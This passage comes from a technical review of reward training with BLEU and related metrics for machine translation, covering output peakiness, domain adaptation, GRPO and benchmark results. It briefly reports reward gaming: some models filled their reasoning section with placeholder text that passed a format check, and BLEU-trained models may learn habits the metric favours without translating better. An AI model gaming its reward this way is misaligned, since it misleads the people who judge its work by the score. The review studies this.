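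The ranks of the reference words also matched the simulation. When the original model did not rank the reference word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. After training with the BLEU reward, more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change at lower ranks. Training with the constant reward produced a similar pattern.

The constant reward changed the ranking of the words in some contexts, which the simplest form of the peakiness explanation does not account for. If training only sharpened each distribution and left the ranking unchanged, greedy decoding would give exactly the same output as before. Beam search might not, because it compares products of probabilities over several positions.

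### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that the test was too narrow. A model that trains further on text it already knows has little to learn from any reward, so a good reward and a useless one may produce similar results. They therefore compared two situations, using small German–English Transformers and two datasets. WMT15 has about 3.9 million sentence pairs, and IWSLT14 has about 160,000 pairs from recorded talks.

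In the in-domain runs, a model trained on IWSLT14 was trained further on the same data with BLEU as the reward. In the domain-adaptation runs, a model trained on WMT15 was trained further on IWSLT14 with the same reward. The policy-gradient runs scored one sampled translation per sentence, and the MRT runs scored five, without adding the reference translation. The experiments also measured next-word spread, as Choshen and colleagues did, here using the average probability of the most likely word and of the ten most likely words.

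The table shows each method's BLEU score with a beam size of five, averaged over three runs, and the relative change in the average probability of the most likely word.

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Top word, in-domain | Adaptation BLEU | Top word, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| Plain policy gradient | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
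| Reward rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | +24% | 23.50 | +88% |
| Policy gradient with baseline | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
| MRT | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
| Self-training | – | – | 20.35 | +99% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 29.38 | +25% |

In-domain, no method gained much more than 0.5 BLEU, and the constant reward gained almost nothing. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the gain that Choshen and colleagues saw with a constant reward. This doesn't quite refute their explanation, because the constant reward barely sharpened the in-domain model. The run can't show what sharpening would have done to BLEU.

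The results are much clearer for domain adaptation. The plain policy gradient gained 2.3 BLEU, the version with a baseline 4.2 and MRT 6.7. The constant reward raised peakiness more than any of them but didn't raise BLEU. If peakiness were enough to improve translation, the constant-reward model should have gained the most.

The constant reward probably did worse than the table suggests. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores deteriorated under it, yet in the table all three runs have exactly the BLEU of the starting model, so the table seems to pair that score with the peakiness of a trained checkpoint. A learning rate ten times lower prevented the deterioration but gained only 0.09 BLEU.

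All four methods made the model more certain, but the constant reward made it more certain of the wrong words. The constant reward lowered the probability of the reference words by an average of 0.123, while the plain policy gradient raised it by 0.095, the policy gradient with a baseline by 0.103, and MRT by 0.126.

Even with a useful reward, the model's certainty grew much more than its agreement with the reference. The reported changes imply that the most likely word had an average probability of about 0.45 before domain adaptation. MRT raised this by 0.48, to about 0.93, but raised the probability of the reference words by only 0.126. Valid synonyms may account for part of the gap, since each sentence has only one reference. But a program that uses the probabilities to flag doubtful translations would flag far fewer after MRT.

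Supervised fine-tuning on the IWSLT14 references reached a higher BLEU score, 29.38, and raised the average probability of the most likely word less, to about 0.57. Training directly on references is therefore the better choice for anyone who has them for the new kind of text. Kiegeland and Kreutzer were studying the case where people can rate translations but nobody has written references, and they used BLEU in place of the ratings. In the self-training runs, the model learned from its own translations of the new sentences and became peakier without translating any better, which shows that it needed the ratings as well as the new source sentences.

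These runs do not completely separate BLEU from peakiness, because runs with higher BLEU also tended to have peakier output distributions. Across the nine in-domain reward runs (the five in the table and four that vary the sampling), the rank correlation between the two is about 0.83. The best counterexample comes from domain adaptation, where rescaling the reward added 0.9 BLEU over the plain policy gradient at almost the same peakiness. Sharpening is not sufficient for a gain, but every reward run with a substantial gain also sharpened the model.

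Runs with a baseline ended up slightly peakier than runs without one, both in-domain and in domain adaptation. A baseline removes the constant part of a plain BLEU reward, which can sharpen the distribution without favouring better translations. If that constant part were the main cause of the sharpening, the runs with a baseline should have ended up less peaky. The result fits better with the other prediction, that maximising expected reward pulls the model towards a single translation.

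Kiegeland and Kreutzer also changed the temperature τ, a number by which the program divides the logits before it computes probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so less probable words are sampled more often. In domain adaptation, sampling at 1.2 held the rise in the top word's probability to 79% but also reduced BLEU to 21.58, compared with 95% and 23.82 at 0.8. On unfamiliar text, the more varied samples were apparently too often bad. In-domain, the higher temperature and the baseline each moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks. Words can therefore rise from below second place, contrary to what the simulation suggested, although this made little difference to BLEU.

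Models with peakier output distributions also depended less on search. In-domain, the MRT model scored 34.52 BLEU with greedy decoding, while the starting model scored 34.12 with a beam of five. Widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the starting model's score by 0.24 BLEU and the MRT model's by 0.05. This partial protection is useful in practice because larger beams often make neural translations worse.

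### What remains of the dispute

The two papers show that a BLEU reward reduces the spread of the next-word distribution, but that this reduction alone is not enough to adapt a model to new text. Most of the gain on new text comes from the information in the reward. The blog post from Heidelberg University, where Kiegeland worked, had noted a similar pattern in earlier studies, where reward training gave large gains when the domain changed or when it was combined with likelihood training, and smaller gains over well-tuned models.

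The in-domain disagreement is unresolved. A constant reward added 0.41 BLEU in one paper and 0.01 in the other, and a baseline stopped learning in one and helped in the other. Several differences between the set-ups could matter. Choshen and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each word from 20 completions, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer gave every word of a sentence the same score. Choshen and colleagues' model was also larger, with 512 units per word vector against 256 for Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain model and 128 for their domain-adaptation model, and it was trained on WMT15 rather than the much smaller IWSLT14. The learning rates and their schedules differed too. Neither paper repeats the other's runs while changing one of these factors at a time, so we don't know which of them produced the extra 0.4 BLEU.

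That gain is small. Choshen and colleagues describe it as very stable across trials, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it could have several mundane causes other than the reward. The gains of 4 to 7 BLEU in domain adaptation are much harder to explain without the reward.

Neither paper counted how many different translations the model could still produce, but a rough calculation suggests that the number fell sharply. Suppose the model's most probable word had the same probability at every position in a 20-word sentence. At about 0.93, the average that MRT reached in domain adaptation, one sample in four would choose that word every time and so produce the same translation. At the starting average of 0.45, fewer than one sample in a million would. In real sentences the model is more certain of some words than others, so these figures only indicate the scale.

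### Large language models

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output distribution much narrower before reward training begins. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes translation models for 1,600 languages, including an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. The team first tried GRPO with the average of BLEU and chrF++ as the reward. When they applied reward training to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, they encountered low entropy and vanishing gradients.

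A peaky model often produces groups of identical samples, which give GRPO no training signal. *Omnilingual MT* therefore switched to groups of 64, which are less often uniform, and to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips uniform groups and leaves more room for unlikely words to gain probability. It also restored the KL penalty, and in the final reward it replaced BLEU with a learned metric, MetricX, weighted equally with chrF++.

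In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much output diversity each stage of training removes. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers release a copy after every stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and used a neural network to compare their meanings. The 15 tasks included summarisation, mathematics and story writing, but not translation.

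For the models that reason step by step before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the variety in the base model's output. The later reward stage, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, restored 4 points. For the models that answer directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, training on preferences between pairs of answers removed another 23 points, and the reward stage removed 5 more. Models that went straight from pre-training to reward training kept 93% of the original variety.

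The 93% is probably too optimistic for the translation runs by Feng and colleagues, which also skipped the supervised stage but used BLEU as the reward. In principle, a reward for correctness scores all correct answers equally, while BLEU scores one wording above other correct translations. How much variety survived also depended on the task. In the models that answer directly, the reward stage alone removed 37% of the base variety on a set of school mathematics problems, where one solution method became dominant.

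Samples can vary in wording or in meaning, and one kind of variety can rise while the other falls. When the Olmo models that reason step by step wrote stories, an n-gram measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This pattern is often desirable in translation, where the wording may vary but the meaning should stay the same. Ambiguous sentences are the exception, because a loss of variety in meaning can remove the correct reading.

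Losing variety may also be harmless if the lost outputs were wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong outputs from narrowing among the correct ones. Narrowing among correct outputs made up 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The same analysis of translations would show whether reward training removes synonyms or errors, but it would require judging which samples are correct, which BLEU can't do.

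In studies of GRPO and similar methods outside translation, reward training consistently lowers the entropy of the next-word distribution. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first word of each answer fell steadily during training, and variety in meaning and style fell with it. Entropy was much lower after training on high-reward examples than after training on low-reward ones, so the model was not simply becoming more certain about everything.

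*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy fell most steeply when the model was trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and stayed high when it was trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. A plain BLEU reward is never negative, so training with it resembles training only on tokens with advantages of zero or above.

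Task scores may not reveal this. In the same study, one model ended with an entropy of 0.118 when trained with one update per batch of samples and 0.023 with two. Its average scores on the main benchmarks were nearly the same, 44.1 and 44.8.

Papers on translation with GRPO report training problems more often than they measure output variety, and some of the clearest reports involve rewards other than BLEU. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a Tibetan run that collapsed during long training. The rewards within each group became nearly equal, and adding a small constant (0.0001) to stabilize the calculation did not prevent the collapse. The paper recommends stopping early, based on the score on separate test sentences. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on Tencent's translation model, describes repetitive outputs late in training and a penalty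 added to reduce them. The reward combined learned metrics, a language model's ratings and a check on terminology. These failures show that replacing BLEU does not by itself keep training stable.

### Reasoning that collapses into templates

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they translate, and reward training can narrow that text as well. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains. They used GRPO with a mixed reward and gave the model no examples of reasoning beforehand. The model soon began repeating a few stock sentences. In Chinese–English translation, three templates made up about 73% of all its reasoning.

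In the most common template (43%), the model writes that it will identify the key phrases and their meanings and then construct a coherent English sentence. The second (25%) is a shorter version of this. In the third (6%), the model writes only that it will translate the Chinese sentence into English. None of the three contains anything about the particular sentence being translated.

Only the reasoning collapsed; the translations improved during the same training. Ye and colleagues tried BLEU, two learned metrics and two mixtures as rewards, and the reasoning stayed short under all of them, so the collapse is not specific to BLEU. Their similarity measure compares the reasoning for different source sentences, so it does not capture sample variety either. It equals 1 when a neural network represents the meaning of two texts as vectors pointing in the same direction. The average similarity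 was 0.89 after reward training alone and 0.51 for their full method, which first trains the model on about 7,000 worked examples of reasoning.

The reward may explain the collapse. The program scores the format and the final translation, and every word of the reasoning is credited with that score. If a stock sentence leads to as good a translation as a careful analysis, the reward doesn't favor the analysis. Feng and colleagues found that models translated about as well when trained without a reasoning step, which suggests that the reasoning often contributed little. Some of their Llama and Tower models also filled the reasoning section with placeholder text that passed the format check.

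The templates may still have reduced translation quality. Ye and colleagues report the average of BLEU and two learned metrics on text from the training domains. The original model scored 61.99, reward training without worked examples raised the score to 64.18, and the full method reached 64.77. Most of the improvement thus came without useful reasoning, and better reasoning may account for some of the remaining 0.6 points.

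A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse when the model started without worked examples. The penalty had more effect once the model had learned from such examples. Its reasoning then averaged 278 tokens with β at 0.001, but shrank to 130 with no penalty. Feng and colleagues had found instead that the penalty limited the length. The starting models may explain the difference, since the penalty keeps a model close to its original behavior, whether that is long reasoning or short answers.

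## Benchmark scores: where a BLEU reward helps

Published results for a BLEU reward range from a slight loss to a gain of about seven BLEU points. The large gains come mostly from weak starting models or from domain adaptation, where Kiegeland and Kreutzer reported gains of up to 6.7 points. When the starting model is strong and the text is from a domain it was trained on, the reward usually adds about half a point.

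### Gains from 2015 to 2018

Many of these experiments used the same small dataset, the German–English talks of IWSLT 2014. Ranzato and colleagues trained on about 153,000 of its sentence pairs. Their MIXER method, which extends the reward backwards in stages, raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73.

In the same year, Shen and colleagues applied MRT to much larger datasets. BLEU rose from 29.88 to 31.30 for English–French and from 16.45 to 18.02 for English–German. For Chinese–English it rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets, far more than later studies gained on familiar text. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese–English gain was larger because that data had four references per sentence, while the other pairs had one, and because Chinese differs more from English than French or German does. The distance between the languages probably explains little of the larger gain, because Wu,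 Tian and colleagues later gained only 0.75 points on Chinese–English with a more modern model.

MIXER and MRT both reward a sentence as a whole. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate a separate reward for each word. They trained a second network, the critic, which takes the reference and the words written so far and predicts how much each possible next word will eventually add to the BLEU score. The translation model, or actor, then shifts probability towards the words with high predictions. Combined with likelihood training, this raised BLEU from 27.56 to 28.53 on IWSLT 2014, and from 30.71 to 31.13 on English–French, which had more than 12 million sentence pairs.

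In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Edunov, Ott and colleagues compared five ways of training on whole sentences. All five generate a set of candidate translations and score them with BLEU. One is a version of MRT, and the others use various methods to train the model to rank the candidate with the highest BLEU score above the others. Combined with likelihood training, the five methods raised the score on IWSLT 2014 from 32.23 to between 32.55 and 32.84, with the version of MRT scoring highest. Scores varied by only about 0.1 between repeated runs, so the gain is real, but the exact form of the objective made little difference.

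Wu, Tian and colleagues then tested the reward on Transformers and averaged at least five runs per setting. BLEU rose from 27.02 to 27.48 for English–German, from 34.12 to 34.63 for English–Chinese and from 24.29 to 25.04 for Chinese–English.

These gains are much smaller with beam search than with greedy decoding. MIXER's three-point gain came from greedy decoding. In Bahdanau and colleagues' English–French experiment, the gain was 1.52 points with greedy decoding and 0.42 with beam search. On IWSLT 2014, a policy gradient with a simple baseline gained 1.59 points with greedy decoding and lost 0.11 with beam search. A likely reason is that sharpened models depend less on search, as in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments. The reward is still useful when speed matters, since Ranzato and colleagues estimate that greedy decoding is at least ten times faster than a beam of ten.

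### Better starting models leave less to gain

By 2020, likelihood training alone scored far higher on IWSLT 2014 than any of the early reward-trained systems. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020), it reached 34.7 BLEU, and MRT added 0.5. The table orders the results on this dataset by starting score. All the results except MIXER's use beam search or a similarly strong decoder.

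| Study and method | Likelihood model | With BLEU reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues, MIXER (greedy) | 17.74 | 20.73 | +2.99 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, actor-critic, convolutional encoder | 21.46 | 22.45 | +0.99 |
| Edunov and colleagues, MRT, older network | 23.93 | 26.68 | +2.75 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, actor-critic, recurrent encoder | 27.56 | 28.53 | +0.97 |
| Ive and colleagues, actor-critic with entropy bonus | 29.8 | 29.6 | −0.2 |
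| Edunov and colleagues, MRT, newer network | 32.23 | 32.84 | +0.61 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, MRT | 34.12 | 34.68 | +0.56 |
| Wang and Sennrich, MRT | 34.7 | 35.2 | +0.5 |

Models that started below 28 gained between one and three points, and none that started above 29 gained more than 0.61. The studies prepared and scored the text differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable across rows, but each gain compares two models from the same study. The two rows from Edunov and colleagues make the fairest comparison. The same team used the same kind of objective on an older and a newer type of network, and the older one gained over four times as much. (They also changed some training settings, including how they scaled the BLEU scores.)

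Gains on English–French were also smaller when the starting score was higher. Shen and colleagues gained 1.42 points from a start of 29.88. Edunov and colleagues gained 0.37 from 40.58, and 0.20 after improving the network to a starting score of 41.02.

In 2021, Ive and colleagues published their own comparison on IWSLT 2014. Their likelihood model scored 29.8, against 20.73 for MIXER, 28.53 for the actor-critic method of Bahdanau and colleagues, and 29.36 for a 2018 variant of that method with an entropy bonus. They copied the three reward-trained scores from the original papers, which used other networks, so the comparison is poor evidence that likelihood training beats reward training. It does show how much of the early advantage a better starting model could provide without any reward. Ive and colleagues' own model scored 29.6 when trained with a BLEU reward, slightly below their likelihood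 model. They attribute this partly to the entropy bonus, which led the model to write 2.8% more placeholders for unknown words.

Some of the early gain also made up for weak likelihood training. Bahdanau and colleagues rebuilt a model similar to Ranzato and colleagues' and reached 19.33 BLEU with likelihood training alone, compared with 17.74 for the original. That difference is more than half of MIXER's gain. They also found that training on sampled outputs slowed progress on the training data but improved scores on held-out sentences. They think the samples act like more varied training data. On a small dataset, where models easily overfit, this could produce part of the gain even if the model learned little from the reward itself.

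But a better starting model does not always gain less from the reward. Edunov and colleagues tried label smoothing, which changes likelihood training so that the target gives a little probability to every word in the vocabulary. This makes the model's output distribution flatter. With label smoothing, the likelihood model scored 32.21 and the reward added 0.64. Without it, the likelihood model scored 31.74 and the reward added only 0.33. They think the flatter distribution is a better starting point. This fits the mathematics, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few words produces few different candidates to learn from.

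### Which training choices mattered

Mixing the reward with likelihood training gave larger gains than the reward alone in both large comparisons. In a test with five candidates per sentence, Edunov and colleagues gained 0.24 points from the reward alone and 0.64 from the mixed loss. For Wu, Tian and colleagues, the reward alone added 0.21 to 0.43 points and the mixed loss 0.46 to 0.75. A weight of 0.3 on the likelihood term worked best for both teams, but the two weights aren't equivalent because Wu, Tian and colleagues used a larger reward scale, which weakens the likelihood term.

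Edunov and colleagues got better results when they produced the translations to score with beam search rather than random sampling, at every set size they tried. Wu, Tian and colleagues found sampling better, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The difference may come from how the teams used the scores. Edunov and colleagues compared up to 16 candidates with one another, so even a set of similar translations contained some above the average and some below it. Wu, Tian and colleagues used a plain policy gradient without a baseline in this test, so training with beam search mostly reinforced translations the model was already likely to produce.

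Wu, Tian and colleagues found that two refinements made almost no difference. A learned baseline changed BLEU by at most 0.04. Reward shaping, which credits each word with the change in BLEU that it causes, changed the test score by at most 0.05. They suggest that the model's probabilities were already so concentrated that one sample represented them well. Their conclusion that baselines are unnecessary was a bit hasty, according to the blog post from Heidelberg University, because other studies had found baselines useful. Wu, Tian and colleagues also did not try averaging over several samples, according to the post.

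Extra text helped much more than the reward. Wu, Tian and colleagues added 4 million Chinese and 7 million English sentences that had no translations, and used translation models to translate them. Likelihood training on the enlarged data raised Chinese–English BLEU from 24.29 to 26.13. The reward still added another 0.60, compared with 0.75 without the extra text.

In another run, the reward compared samples with the model's own beam-search translations of the extra Chinese text. BLEU rose from 24.29 to 25.22, slightly above the 25.04 reached with human references. The reward can't be credited with the whole gain, because the mixed loss also trained on the machine translations directly. Likelihood training on the human and machine translations together reached 25.31 without any reward.

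### Invented content in unfamiliar domains

Translation models sometimes write fluent text that has nothing to do with the source, especially when the source is unlike their training data. Researchers call this hallucination. Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias partly caused it. After a wrong start, a model that relies too much on its own earlier words can continue fluently while ignoring the source.

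To test this, they trained a German–English model on medical text and then trained it further with MRT on the same text. The reward was smoothed sentence-level BLEU, with four candidates per sentence and no reference among them. They tested the model on medical text and on four other kinds: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. The model received no training on these four, whereas Kiegeland and Kreutzer had rewarded theirs on the new kind of text.

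BLEU hardly changed on medical text (58.9 to 58.8), but its average on the four unfamiliar kinds of text rose from 11.2 to 12.0. A German–Romansh model trained on legal text followed the same pattern. After MRT, its BLEU stayed at 53.9 on legal text and rose from 18.0 to 18.7 on blogs.

More importantly, MRT reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar text, a result that does not depend on BLEU. Two German speakers rated translations for fluency and for whether they conveyed the source, and the study counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. MRT lowered the hallucination rate from 33% to 26%, and from 35% to 29% for a model trained without label smoothing. Each figure comes from 500 translations, and both reductions are statistically significant. On medical text, only 1–2% of the likelihood models' translations were hallucinations, so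 there was little to improve.

For the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the likelihood model wrote "Do not pass it", and the MRT model wrote "We have found it". For a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth, the likelihood model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet. The MRT model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also wrong, but "dleugner" at least resembles the German word "Ableugner" (denier).

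To look for the cause, Wang and Sennrich also compared the word probabilities of the correct reference with those of an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. The likelihood model gave clearly higher probabilities to the reference only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar, so they didn't favor a return to the correct translation after a wrong start. MRT raised the probabilities of later words in both sentences, but more in the reference.

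This also helps explain why wide beams can lead to hallucinations. A hallucination with an unlikely first word can stay in a wide beam and later score higher than the correct translation. With a beam of 50, the likelihood model hallucinated in 39% of translations and the MRT model in 32%. MRT's advantage in BLEU grew from 0.8 points with a beam of 4 to 1.5 points with a beam of 50.

The experiment does not show whether the BLEU reward or training on the model's own output caused the improvement. MRT combines both, and a BLEU reward gives hallucinated samples low scores because they share few words with the reference. A comparison with a method such as Data as Demonstrator, which trains on the model's own words without a reward, could separate the two effects. The improved model was still unusable on this text. A quarter of its translations were hallucinations, and an older statistical system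 from earlier work had almost the same BLEU score, 11.8.

### Speech translation

Recent studies have used BLEU rewards to train models that translate recorded speech into text. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, IBM Research trained Granite Speech models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on CoVoST 2, a dataset of English recordings with German translations. The researchers sampled eight translations per recording and used BLEU as the reward.

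GRPO raised the smaller model's score from 29.06 to 31.47 BLEU, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 30.50. GRPO raised the larger model's score from 32.48 to 35.08, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 31.62. GRPO's gains of 2.4 and 2.6 points are much larger than the usual half point. The models could already translate speech but had not been trained on CoVoST 2, so part of the gain may be domain adaptation.

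Kiegeland and Kreutzer found the opposite in domain adaptation, where supervised fine-tuning clearly beat every reward method. One possible reason is that Granite Speech started with better translations, so its samples may have been good enough to learn from and it had less to gain from imitating the references. GRPO took far more computing than supervised fine-tuning, up to 24 hours on four high-end processors for the smaller model, but the team reports that giving supervised fine-tuning a similar amount of computing brought little improvement. GRPO training diverged without a KL penalty, although some other recent GRPO runs for translation have managed without one.

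Dong and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni model to transcribe English speech and then translate it into Arabic, Chinese, German or Japanese. They compared BLEU with chrF++ as the reward for the translation. On validation data from CoVoST 2, the model scored 34.72 BLEU when trained with the chrF++ reward and 34.64 with the BLEU reward. On a second dataset, FLEURS, it scored higher with the BLEU reward, at 28.53 compared with 28.32.

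These differences are too small to favour either metric, so Dong and colleagues chose chrF++ for its slightly more accurate transcripts. They made the comparison with the reference added to each group of samples and did not repeat it after removing the reference. In the final tests, GRPO with the chrF++ reward scored 0.82 BLEU points above supervised fine-tuning on CoVoST 2 and 0.67 on FLEURS.

Adding the reference to the group had mixed effects. It raised BLEU in the IBM team's translation runs. In Dong and colleagues' runs with the chrF++ reward, it lowered both BLEU and chrF++ on FLEURS. On CoVoST 2, it raised BLEU from 33.45 to 34.72 but lowered chrF++ from 44.05 to 43.04, even though both metrics count overlap.

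### When the reward is also the test

Testing a BLEU-trained model with BLEU scores it on the same metric it was trained to maximise. The test sentences are new, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers, but it may have learned habits that BLEU favours, such as always choosing the wording most common in references, without conveying the meaning any better. A gain of half a point could come from such habits or from better translation.

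Scores on other metrics are a partial check. Shen and colleagues trained models with three rewards, BLEU, TER and NIST, and tested each model on all three metrics. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams. These are their results on the Chinese–English validation set.

| Training | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | NIST |
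|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU reward | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| TER reward | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| NIST reward | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

The BLEU reward improved BLEU, TER and NIST, and even gave a slightly better TER than the TER reward did. Shen and colleagues think this may be because the rewards score single sentences, while the tests score the whole corpus. The TER reward improved TER by seven points, but BLEU fell slightly and NIST fell sharply, so testing only on TER would have shown a large improvement and missed both declines.

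The IBM team also compared rewards, but for answering questions about recordings rather than for translation. They tried BLEU, METEOR (an overlap metric that also credits synonyms and related word forms) and three versions of ROUGE. The BLEU reward had the best average over six metrics, 65.77, and METEOR came second with 63.89. BLEU is one of those six metrics. Without it, the BLEU reward still leads, 69.9 to 69.1, even though the metrics used as the other rewards are still included in the average, but its lead is less than half as large.

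Most of these metrics compare a translation's wording with the same reference, so they share many of BLEU's weaknesses. TER, for example, counts one edit whether a model replaces "stop" with "discontinue" or with "double". BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words, is a somewhat more independent check. In the IBM translation runs, GRPO raised it from 86.04 to 86.90 for the smaller model and from 87.26 to 87.64 for the larger one. The hallucination ratings in Wang and Sennrich's study are stronger evidence, because people compared the translations with the source.

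### The practical case for BLEU

BLEU is an attractive reward partly because it takes little compute. It only counts n-grams, so training needs no second neural network to score the samples and no human ratings to train one. The IBM team mentioned neural rewards such as BERTScore as an option but used BLEU and similar metrics because of limited computing power.

The counting is also fast. For 32 outputs of 256 tokens on an inexpensive cloud machine, a standard Python library took 42 milliseconds and Filipek's tool took 11. Single sentences are usually much shorter than 256 tokens, so either program should be fast enough for ordinary translation training. The speed-up from Filipek's tool matters mainly for long outputs and large batches.

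Generating the samples takes much more computation than scoring them, and a faster metric doesn't reduce it. Edunov and colleagues could process 26 times as much data when they generated all candidates before training instead of producing new ones at each step. But the old candidates no longer reflected what the model would write, and BLEU was 32.44 instead of 32.85, which removed most of the gain from the reward.

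BLEU also requires a reference for every training sentence, while COMETKiwi does not. Anyone who has those references can use them for supervised fine-tuning, which takes much less compute, although Granite Speech did better when they were used for a BLEU reward.

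## Tests on ambiguous words, rare words and unfamiliar text

A model's BLEU score can rise while it gets worse at translating particular words, because the score is computed over thousands of sentences and a few wrong senses barely change it. The two-sense calculation predicts that a BLEU reward can remove the rarer senses of ambiguous words. When Ive and colleagues tested reward-trained models on ambiguous words, their BLEU-rewarded model did not consistently lose rare senses. But that model was also trained with an entropy bonus, and they did not run the test on a model without one.

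### Two rewards in one framework

Ive and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. With BLEU as the reward, training has three stages. First, the actor trains on likelihood until it stops improving. The critic then learns to predict the reward for each possible next word, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' method. Finally, the two networks train together. The actor samples translations, a program scores them and stores them in a memory, and both networks learn from random samples of that memory.

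The reward is BLEU+1 minus a penalty for any difference in length from the reference. Training uses the lower of the predictions from two copies of the critic, so that the estimates don't grow too large. The predictions also include the entropy of later words, so a word that leaves several good continuations open gets a higher value than one that leaves few. Likelihood training continues alongside the reward with a weight of 0.1.

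The entropy bonus is small. Ive and colleagues give its weight as 0.01 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix, and they also scaled up the BLEU reward, which makes the bonus relatively weaker. In the castle example, a weight of 0.01 still gave the more common meaning over 99.9% of the probability at the optimum. The likelihood term or early stopping may therefore do more than the bonus to preserve rare meanings.

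Their second model uses no BLEU score. Whenever the actor samples a word, the program gives that word one of four labels at random. A small network, the discriminator, then predicts the label z from the source sentence x and the word w. The reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid x, w) - \log \tfrac{1}{4}$$

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the label the word received. If the actor often uses a word for a given sentence, that word collects all four labels, the discriminator can do no better than 1/4, and the reward is 0. If the actor has used the word only once or twice, the discriminator can memorise its label, and at q = 0.9 the reward is 1.28. The reward thus favours less frequent word choices. (This works only once the discriminator has learned the label. A confident guess at a fresh random label would earn less than 0 on average.)

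This unsupervised reward doesn't depend on whether the word is right, so a correct translation of a rare sense and a rare mistake can get the same reward. The model therefore has to learn accuracy from likelihood training.

### Captions from other collections

Both models translate English image captions into French or German and were trained on the 29,000 training captions in the Multi30K dataset. The 2016 test captions come from the same collection as the training data, while the 2017 and COCO test captions come from other collections. For comparison, Ive and colleagues trained ERAC on the same captions. ERAC is an earlier actor-critic model with a BLEU reward, introduced in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018). The table gives BLEU scores.

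| Training | French 2016 | French 2017 | French COCO | German 2016 | German 2017 | German COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 57.5 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 31.9 | 27.2 |
| ERAC | 59.4 | 51.2 | 42.5 | 38.9 | 31.4 | 25.0 |
| Soft actor-critic, BLEU reward | 57.9 | 51.7 | 44.4 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 27.7 |
| Soft actor-critic, unsupervised reward | 56.9 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 31.6 | 26.6 |

ERAC did best on the familiar captions and worst on COCO, where its German score fell by 2.2 points. On the 2016 captions, its German score rose slightly, but METEOR fell from 57.2 to 56.1. Soft actor-critic with a BLEU reward gained little on familiar captions but had the highest scores on COCO. Ive and colleagues conclude that their method overfits less.

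ERAC (entropy-regularised actor-critic) and soft actor-critic both have an entropy bonus, so comparing them doesn't isolate the bonus's effect on BLEU training. The main difference is that ERAC learns only from fresh samples, whereas soft actor-critic also reuses stored ones. The two methods also use different numbers of critic networks, and Ive and colleagues ran ERAC with Dai and colleagues' code. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

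It is also unclear which differences are larger than chance. The paper's significance markers are little help because the appendix has them beside some unchanged scores, such as a METEOR score of 53.1 under both likelihood and reward training, but not beside ERAC's drop of 2.2 BLEU.

Ive and colleagues trained a language model on the Multi30K captions and measured its perplexity on the three test sets, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. It was 44 on the 2016 captions, 80 on the 2017 captions and 78 on COCO, so COCO may not be the least familiar of the three. COCO is small, with 461 images according to *A Visual Attention Grounding Neural Model for Multimodal Machine Translation* (2018). Unlike the other two sets, it consists of captions chosen for their potentially ambiguous verbs, as *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017) explains.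 ERAC's drop on COCO could therefore mean that it handles ambiguous verbs badly, but Ive and colleagues did not score its word choices.

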